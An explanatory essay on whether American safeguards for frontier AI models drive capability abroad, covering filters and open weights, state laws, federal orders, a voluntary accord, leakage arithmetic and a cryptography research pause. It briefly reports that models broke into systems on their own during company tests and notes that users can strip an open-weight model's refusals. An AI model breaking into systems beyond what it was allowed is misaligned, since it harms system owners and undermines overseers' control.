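# Do US safeguards on frontier AI push capabilities abroad, and is that a reason to drop them?

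## What do US rules and safeguards ask of frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies make many of them, and those companies, several US states and the federal government have each adopted safeguards for them. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from using the models for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, and to catch models that act in ways nobody intended. Critics argue that the safeguards give an advantage to foreign developers and to models that nobody oversees, and that the United States should therefore loosen them. Defenders answer that misuse threatens every country and that governments should cooperate against it. Much of what people in this debate call regulation is a company's own decision, so judging between the two sides requires knowing what the safeguards are and who could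 remove them.

### Closed and open weights

A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights private or publish them.

Anthropic's Claude models are closed-weight, meaning the company keeps the weights private. Users send their requests to the company's service, so the company can monitor how people use a model, restrict it or withdraw it. Anthropic used this control in April 2026 when it restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model like R1, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

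The choice determines which safeguards are possible. Suppose a user asks a closed-weight model how to make a nerve agent. A filter, often a smaller AI model trained to spot dangerous requests, may block the message before the main model processes it. If the message gets through, the main model's training should lead it to refuse. A second filter may check the answer before it reaches the user. The developer can also look for a pattern in the account's other requests and ban the account. The refusal is a model-level safeguard because it comes from the model's training. The filters, monitoring and ban are system-level safeguards, which are part of the service around the model.

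When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the only safeguard left is the model's refusals, and the user can edit the parameters that produce them. A company that hosts the model can add its own filters, but users can avoid these by downloading the model and running it themselves.

### What the companies do by choice

American developers mostly set their own system-level safeguards, deciding what their filters block, how long they keep records and which accounts they ban. The leading developers also write safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they look for in a new model and what they will do if they find one. Twenty companies promised to write such frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. The commitments are among the lightest of the nine sets of rules and proposals compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the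 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Several companies have also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, test their models before release. These agreements are voluntary too. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by June 2026 it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

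### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have turned part of this practice into law. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the American Enterprise Institute, lists all three as enacted.

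The core duties are similar in each state. A developer must write a safety framework covering a set of severe harms and publish it, with redactions where needed. It must assess whether its models have dangerous capabilities, take measures against the risks it finds, and protect the model weights from theft. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. CSIS found that American frontier bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bills often use thresholds of computing power, cost or revenue to limit the duties to the biggest developers.

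The three laws require developers to have measures against critical incidents but let them choose the measures. For the argument about loosening safeguards, this discretion matters at least as much as the requirements do. According to CSIS, none of the laws prescribes a particular filter. A company that wanted to weaken its filter for hacking requests would have to make the change consistent with its published framework or revise the framework.

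The states differ most on outside evaluation. SB 315 requires developers to have a third party evaluate their models. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York's bill started with one but lost it after fierce opposition. Developers in those two states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer state bills revives the shutdown requirement. California and New York had therefore loosened their proposals considerably before these laws passed.

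The Trump administration wants a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. Congress discussed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December the president signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a national law that included preemption. But an executive order cannot undo a state law. Only the state's legislature, a court or Congress can do that, and Congress has not overridden the three laws.

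### What the president has asked for

The main federal measure is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and its director decides which ones count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer may then choose some of those partners together, to let operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems early.

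Every step is optional for developers. By its express terms, this part of the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The tests for whether a model falls under the review cover only cyber capability, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for the review. The White House had planned to sign it on May 21 but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *New AI Executive Order*, by lawyers at another firm (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), describes the concern as being that the order could invite too much federal regulation. On either account, the White House cut the review by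 two thirds before anyone had tried it, and left it voluntary, to avoid burdening American developers.

It is hard for outsiders to know how much delay the review causes in practice, because the framework that governs it was confidential. On September 9, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework. Their request is in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group.

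The federal government does have binding powers. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whichever model they use. Ten days later, the government used export-control law to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, which is relevant to whether customers switch.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that an order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the new name.

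*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the two-page accord. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into systems on their own. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should also check them. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. The clause on break-ins followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had broken into systems during tests.

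The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force that oversees it agreed on some with the companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The date for the board committee is less firm, since the companies "will aim to have" it meet by January 31, according to the White House statement Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

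None of this is law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, the accord calls for an outside check on whether the controls work, a requirement that California and New York struck from their bills. Six of the largest companies have now promised such a check, with a date for hiring the auditor, though hiring a lenient auditor on December 31 would meet the deadline.

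### What Congress is considering

Congress is considering proposals that would make some of this binding but has passed none. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

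On July 23 Obernolte introduced a fuller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size. It would set uniform national standards to avoid what the sponsors call a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

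Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further. It would place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters, whose sources were two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests, so the terms could change considerably. This is the only measure here that would give Washington a general power to stop a release, which critics of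 safeguards often seem to have in mind.

### What "dropping" a safeguard would mean

The person who could drop a safeguard differs from one to the next.

| Safeguard | Status in December 2026 | Who could drop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters, usage monitoring, account bans | Company choice | The company, within the limits of its published framework |
| Safety frameworks, risk assessments, incident reports | Law in California, New York and Illinois | The state legislature, a court, or Congress through preemption |
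| Evaluation by an outside party | Law in Illinois; a promise by the six signatories of the Accord | As above in Illinois; elsewhere each signatory |
| Government testing before release | Voluntary, under CAISI agreements and the June order | The company, by declining; the president, by revoking the order |
| Internal safety team, board committee | A promise by the six signatories | Each signatory |
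| Federal power to block a release | Senate draft | Nobody yet, since it does not exist |

The safeguards that users run into are in the first row, and no government wrote them. If Congress overrode all three state laws, a request for exploit code would still meet the same filter unless the developer chose to relax it. A developer might keep the filter because of the risk of lawsuits, nervous business customers or the convictions of its staff. An official who wanted the filters loosened would have to persuade the companies or find some way to compel them, which would be a new regulation.

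Preempting state laws can also increase regulation. The FRONTIER Act would replace three state laws with one federal law that requires independent audits, which SB 53 and RAISE do not. A developer in California could then have a single set of rules but more duties. A bill that overrode state law without replacing it would loosen regulation. Anyone who argues for "dropping the requirements" on grounds of competition therefore needs to say which requirements they mean, because the burden differs as much as the legal status does. Publishing a framework takes staff time, a filter that refuses legitimate work can lose a customer, and a month of review can delay a product.

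### Leakage

The argument from competition claims that safeguards cause leakage, meaning that activity a safeguard stops in one place reappears where the safeguard does not apply. Climate economists use the same word when factories move to a country without a carbon price to avoid paying one. The leakage rate is the share of the stopped activity that reappears elsewhere. If a filter stops 100 users from writing malware and 60 of them write it with an open-weight model instead, the rate is 60 percent.

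A high rate does not by itself make a safeguard useless, because the substitute may be worse at the job. Let S be the number of harmful attempts that the safeguard stops, L the leakage rate, and h the harm that a relocated attempt does compared with the harm it would have done on the original model. The harm avoided, counted in original attempts, is then

S × (1 − L × h).

If 60 percent of the 100 stopped attempts move to an open-weight model that is half as useful to the attacker, the filter has prevented the equivalent of 100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 70 attempts. The figures are invented, but they show that the dispute is over the sizes of L and h. The benefit falls to zero only when L × h reaches 1, for instance when every attacker switches and the substitute is just as good. The safeguard does net harm only if relocated attempts are more dangerous than the originals would have been. That could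 happen if the developer would have spotted the attacker and warned the victims, whereas nobody monitors a private copy. The size of h depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and L depends mostly on what attackers do.

The formula covers misuse but not the business and national advantage lost because of safeguards. These losses arise in three ways, each of which requires different evidence.

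A company that finds American rules too heavy could train its models in another country, or its founders could start it there. The relevant rules are those that bind the developer, especially state laws, and moving would help only if the other country required less. European Union rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law does.

When a filter refuses a security engineer's request, the engineer can switch to a foreign service or download an open-weight model, and so can a criminal. The engineer's switch is a loss to the American company, while the criminal's switch shifts misuse elsewhere, so a count of departing users doesn't show how much harm has moved with them. Filters, account bans and limits on access can all lead users to switch. The state laws have little effect on switching, because users don't notice whether a developer has published a framework.

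Rivals can gain ground even if no developer moves and no user switches. If review, testing or extra safety work delays an American model by a month, foreign competitors have another month to catch up. If compliance also takes money and researchers away from building the next model, the gap narrows further. This isn't strictly leakage, because no activity has moved, but it belongs with the other two effects because the complaint is the same, that restrained developers lose ground to unrestrained ones. It is the hardest of the three to measure, since it requires comparing the pace of American development with what it would have been without the safeguards.

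## Why would rivalry be a reason to weaken safeguards?

People who want lighter safeguards because of foreign competition give different reasons. Some fear that the United States will lose time in a race with China. Others think restraint achieves nothing, since somebody abroad will release the same capability anyway. Security specialists often complain that safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers. A speaker can make all three arguments at once, but they depend on different facts, and evidence for one can count against another.

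### Losing time in a race

David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", has argued for years that regulation could make America lose its lead in AI. In June 2026, a week after the president's order on testing, he warned that the country could lose the race with China if it tried to create "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He put the American lead at six to nine months, so "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In 2025, CIO Dive reported, he called it a fallacy to think the lead was so large that America could do as it liked.

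The release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, gave Sacks a new example for his case against AI regulation in July 2026. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote, and he thought the country could win in AI the same way "while addressing risks in a targeted way". *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) treated the post as a possible answer to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests. Swanson (2026) drew a similar lesson for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*. He thought that two new Chinese models should jolt the United States out of its fears about AI and that competition is often the best regulation.

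AI companies have made the argument too. In a March 2025 filing to the government, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). In the same filing, OpenAI warned of regulatory arbitrage, the advantage gained from differences between jurisdictions' rules. It argued that American states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden falls mostly on American companies.

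This argument works only if safeguards use up a meaningful part of the lead, loosening them would recover that time, and the lead has value that lasts after rivals catch up. On Sacks's figures, a 30-day review that delayed a release by 30 days would use between a ninth and a sixth of the lead. But the company can keep training its next model during the review, so the delay need not accumulate from one model to the next. Delays from slower research do accumulate, and a developer working at 90 percent of its normal speed for two years would end up about 2.4 months behind. Critics who say "every month counts" therefore need to show which kind of delay a safeguard causes.

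Others doubt that regulation explains much of China's progress. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that too much American regulation was the reason. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* called the effect of safety rules "too small to matter". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejected the idea that America must move as fast as possible because China will not slow down.

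It is also unclear whom Sacks would have to persuade. Congress has given nobody a general power to block a release. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is right, the administration is causing some of the delay itself, though it says it favors light regulation, and repealing state laws would not remove that delay.

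### Somebody else will release it

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned American restrictions in an interview with Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. He argues that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems. That objection would stand even if the restrictions worked, so it needs a separate answer.

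A safeguard is futile only if, at the time of an attack, attackers can find and run a substitute that does the job about as well as the restricted model. It is not futile just because some people get around it. If an open-weight model matches a closed one nine months later, the safeguard has kept the capability from most people for nine months. The value of that delay depends on whether anyone used it to repair the systems at risk.

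### The cryptography dispute

In December 2026, the futility argument was applied to a real decision in a dispute. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve in a useful amount of time, and AI models have become good at finding shortcuts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks that researchers had found with the company's Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

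Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google also privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cited two people familiar with the matter who said all three companies had paused their research. Google's stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The NSA was also considering rules for future work. Industry researchers might need government security clearances, the agency might see any significant code-breaking result first, and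 companies might have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months and noted that some estimates have China's models only 90 days behind. These figures don't show that the lead shrank to one month. The 90 days is an estimate for AI models in general, and nobody has shown that it holds for code-breaking. The pause also delayed Anthropic in only one field of research.

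Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made a more careful version of the argument in her 2026 article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She favored caution about disclosing discoveries, because defenders need time to assess a weakness and fix it. But she thought slowing the research itself was a mistake, since no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and people come to trust encryption when it survives attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses.

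There is some evidence that others could make the same discoveries. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If two laboratories found such weaknesses within months of each other, a third might too. However, both companies used unreleased models that were among the strongest in the world, and neither has disclosed whether the two teams found the same weaknesses. A laboratory with weaker models and less computing power could need much longer.

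The argument that restraint is futile also doesn't apply to one of the government's worries, which is theft. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A thief would need only access to the files, not a strong model or years of research. Restraint can reduce that risk even if a Chinese laboratory would eventually have found the same result, because the companies would not be holding a poorly protected attack before defenders are ready. Better security at the companies could reduce the risk as much with less loss of research, so the case for a pause depends on how bad that security is.

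The companies' conduct follows Goldwasser's distinction fairly closely. The joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, but the companies have also restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and added safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These positions are consistent because a foreign laboratory that rediscovers an attack has to do the work itself, whereas a customer whose request goes through gets the result for the price of a subscription. Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving their own systems to newer encryption, and have brought the date forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The longer an attacker takes to rediscover the weaknesses, the more systems the two companies and everyone else can move.

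Secrecy also has drawbacks. The government has not named the affected algorithms, and Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that frightened organizations would rush the change without proper planning, which is more expensive and can take important systems down. The proposed clearances could also shut some non-American cryptographers out of their own results. They may then prefer to work elsewhere, in which case the rule itself would move expertise abroad.

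OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions of this kind, and called encryption a special case. A company head can therefore want fewer rules in general but accept strict ones where the state's own secrets are at stake.

### Turning away the defenders

A security engineer and an attacker may ask a model the same question about where software is weak, and a filter that checks only the question will block both. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, ran into this problem when American models refused to analyze malicious code from a break-in to its own systems. Some providers give vetted researchers special access for defensive work, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find this access much harder to get.

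Refusing to help defenders is more than an inconvenience because they have a lot to gain at present. In an open letter in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others wrote that AI was already giving defenders "new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). They called this the defenders' window. A refusal during that window leaves in place a flaw that an attacker may find later. Castro (2026) applied the same reasoning to the cryptography dispute in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argued that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

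Safeguards weaken defenders more than attackers, however, only if defenders find it harder to replace a model that refuses them. Hugging Face did its analysis with a Chinese open-weight model. If such a model is good enough for an attacker, it is often good enough for a defender too, though the defender loses some time and perhaps some quality by switching. The argument is strongest where attackers can switch freely and defenders can't. For example, a bank may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model, a rule that doesn't bind criminals, or a hospital may have nobody who knows how to run one. The argument is weakest where a developer can tell defenders from attackers and give defenders a less restricted version of its model.

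### Adding up the benefits and costs

The leakage formula given earlier measured only the harm that a safeguard prevents. A decision to keep or drop it also has to count what the safeguard costs:

Net benefit = D(1 − ℓs) − C

The first term is the earlier formula in units of harm. D is the harm the safeguard would prevent if nobody switched, ℓ is the leakage rate, and s is the relative severity of displaced misuse. C is the loss the safeguard causes, including lost sales, slower development and work that defenders could not do. D and C must be in the same unit, which is difficult when D is a small chance of an epidemic and C is a month of delay.

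With the earlier invented figures (D = 100, ℓ = 0.6 and s = 0.5), the safeguard prevents 70 units of harm, so it is worth keeping as long as C is below 70. Other values of ℓ and s give quite different limits, again with D = 100.

| Leakage rate (ℓ) | Relative severity (s) | Harm still prevented | Worth keeping if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 70 | C is below 70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | C is below 50 |
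| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never, if it costs anything |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 10 | C is below 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −20 | Never, even if it costs nothing |

In the second row, every attacker switches, but the safeguard still prevents half of the harm. In the last row, the safeguard does net harm, which can happen only if s is greater than 1 and ℓ is greater than 1/s.

One reason s might exceed 1 is that a developer can't monitor an attacker who downloads its model and runs it privately. The attacker can also train the model further for a particular kind of attack and run as many copies as the hardware allows, without an account that could be suspended. But the attacker has to set the model up, pay for the hardware and accept worse results on tasks where the closed model is better. A skilled group that planned to attack a hundred companies might do more harm after switching, while a novice who needed the best model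 to succeed at all might do none.

The leakage rate ℓ should weight each stopped attempt by the harm it would have done, because a rate based on counting users or requests can be badly wrong when some attackers are more dangerous than others. Suppose safeguards stop 100 attempts, and the 10 made by experts would have caused 90 percent of the harm. If only the experts switch to a substitute, and it is just as good, the leakage rate by count is 10 percent, but 90 percent of the harm has come back.

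In these terms, Sacks is claiming that C is large and Stoica that ℓs is close to 1. The complaint about defenders adds to C. The strongest versions of these claims are hard to reconcile. If rivals match every American capability within weeks, a safeguard prevents little misuse, but moving a month faster also gives America little lead. If America's best models stay well ahead, speed may be valuable, but so is keeping attackers away from those models. Similarly, a free model that fully replaces the closed one for criminals should replace it for most defenders too.

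Someone can consistently hold that safeguards against ransomware are futile and that the US lead matters, because a model six months behind could be good enough to write ransomware while still leaving its country at a military disadvantage. They would need a separate argument that safeguards against biological weapons are futile, since a model six months behind might not be good enough for those.

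### Does deregulation win the race?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether deregulation would help one of them win. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. He says this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that removing rules speeds up development, and that the lead improves national security overall.

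As evidence that a lead would not last, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This supports his view that a temporary advantage is not worth a permanent loss of safety. But a benchmark gap is a weak measure of what a lead is worth. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might let a developer pull further ahead, even if the gap in test scores is small.

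Abiri also denies that rules slow innovation much. He says companies report that well-designed governance makes development smoother, and he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This evidence makes it less likely that rules would set AI developers back much, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a factory may have several years to install a filter, while an AI laboratory's lead may be only weeks.

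Abiri's security argument is most persuasive for misuse. He argues that dangerous capabilities spread, so a country that races without safeguards hands them to its adversaries. But if they spread quickly, an American safeguard won't hold them back for long. The solution is to regulate where the model's origin doesn't matter, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Abiri mentions. A company that screens its orders can catch a dangerous sequence whether the customer designed it with an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Customers can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, which is another kind of leakage.

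The paper's title refers to what happens when every country reasons this way. Each drops its safeguards to gain on the others, none gains much, and all are less safe. It does not follow that one country should keep its safeguards when the others drop theirs. If the safeguard in the invented example costs 80 and America acts alone, with ℓ = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the net benefit is 70 − 80 = −10, so dropping the safeguard looks sensible. If its rivals adopt the same safeguard and ℓ falls to 0.1, the net benefit becomes 95 − 80 = 15. Each country would rather have the safeguard everywhere than nowhere, but has a reason to drop it while the others don't have it.

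*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes this trade-off, in which competition forces governments to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules, and may push them towards clubs of countries with similar interests. The calculation shows only that when a safeguard is not worth it for one country alone, that can be an argument for bringing others in as well as for giving it up. It does not show whether rivals could agree on anything.

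### When a weak rule backfires

A weak safety rule can also make a product less safe even if no company moves abroad. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

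An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism in its simplest version, where safer products earn more. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, so that each earns 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each spends the square of the number of units it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue it would receive. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each company earns 4 and spends 1, for a profit of 3.

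Now the regulator requires the specialist to make the product's safety at least 1.8. The generalist can add no safety, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference. The generalist earns 3.6, and the specialist earns 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule has lowered safety from 2 to 1.8.

If the regulator instead requires 1.2 from the generalist and 2.4 in the finished product, each company adds 1.2 and earns 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. The product is safer than it was without regulation, and both companies earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues found both effects in their more general model too, where the companies also choose how well the product performs.

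The model does not support the claim that regulating one country makes the world less safe. Its two companies work on the same product and share what it earns, and the generalist does less safety work because its regulated partner will make up for it. The United States does not fit the role of the specialist, or China that of the generalist, because their developers sell separate products and compete for customers. A Chinese developer can't rely on an American rival to fix its safety problems, and no regulator can set a minimum safety standard for both.

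The economic model comes closer to the US-China case when an American company adapts a Chinese open-weight model and American law binds only the adapter. But the rule can backfire only if the Chinese developer would otherwise have invested in safety. In the economic model, a developer that gives its AI model away and receives no share of the adapter's revenue has no reason to invest in safety, with or without the rule. The result is a warning about which companies within a supply chain a rule should cover, and gives no reason to expect harm from safeguards that a rival country lacks.

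### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Even if the futility argument is right about a particular case, and an attacker refused by an American model gets equally good help elsewhere, there may still be a reason to refuse. In a similar case that the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined in 1973, an unemployed chemist named George is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who will do the work with more enthusiasm. Counting consequences alone, George should take it, but Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do.

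Most people would not excuse a shopkeeper for selling poison to a customer he knows is planning a murder just because the shop next door also sells it. Similarly, a developer has a reason not to let its model give instructions for making a nerve agent, even if the person asking could get them from another model.

Developers who accept this excuse can also help make it true. Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, imagined in 1975 a hundred bandits who each take one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have made no difference, but together they empty the bowls. Similarly, if five developers each drop a safeguard on the grounds that the other four will, the capability becomes freely available because all five accepted the excuse. Before relying on it, a developer or government should ask whether the others would go ahead regardless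 of its choice.

This reply is strongest when refusing makes no difference to the outcome, since the refuser then gives up nothing by avoiding wrongdoing. If refusing shifts misuse elsewhere and makes it worse, victims are worse off, and they may reasonably care more about that than about the developer's conscience. The reply is also weaker for governments than for individuals, because a government has a duty to protect its citizens from what other people do as well as to avoid doing wrong itself.

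### A renunciation that the other side ignored

The United States once gave up a weapon while its main rival kept it. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defense, without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

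American restraint did not stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons, or convince Soviet scientists that the United States had ended its own program. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet program, later wrote that he had believed the United States still had a secret program until he toured American sites in December 1991.

Yet the decision was defensible as self-interest, and the United States did not reverse it when it learned of the cheating. It gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. It also had reason to fear that its own research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Restraint still had the benefit of not adding to that danger, even though the Soviets cheated. In the terms used above, C was low, and much of D concerned countries other than the main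 rival.

AI models as a whole are a poor match for the 1969 case, because they are very valuable to the economy and the armed forces. Individual safeguards can match it better. A filter that blocks help with making a pathogen more contagious turns away few paying customers, although it can hinder legitimate biologists. An attacker who goes elsewhere may also find worse help. Hacking is a much weaker match, because engineers need the same skill to find and repair flaws that attackers use to exploit them. A country that gives up that skill loses part of its defense.

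## Do safeguards slow American developers or drive them abroad?

David Sacks warned that "every month counts" without specifying how many months the safeguards take. In 2025 Scott Alexander tried to estimate the delay from the safety rules that American legislators were then discussing. He concluded on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the rules would barely reduce the American lead.

### What the rules cost

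Alexander first put American computing power, or compute, at ten times China's, and equated this with a lead of one to two years. A model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, so he assumed that the advantage in compute carries over to the models.

Alexander then estimated what SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal would cost a large developer. The main expense he priced was testing whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would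 cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent in all. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the demands he expected next, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

If the rules add 2 percent to the price of a training run, the same budget buys a run about 2 percent smaller. The American advantage in compute becomes

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

The growth of the industry gives a rough way to turn this into time. According to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, growth makes up for a 2 percent cost in

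365 × ln(1.02) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 6 days,

and for a 1 percent cost in about three. The loss doesn't accumulate, because a developer that pays 2 percent extra for every run stays six days behind where it would have been.

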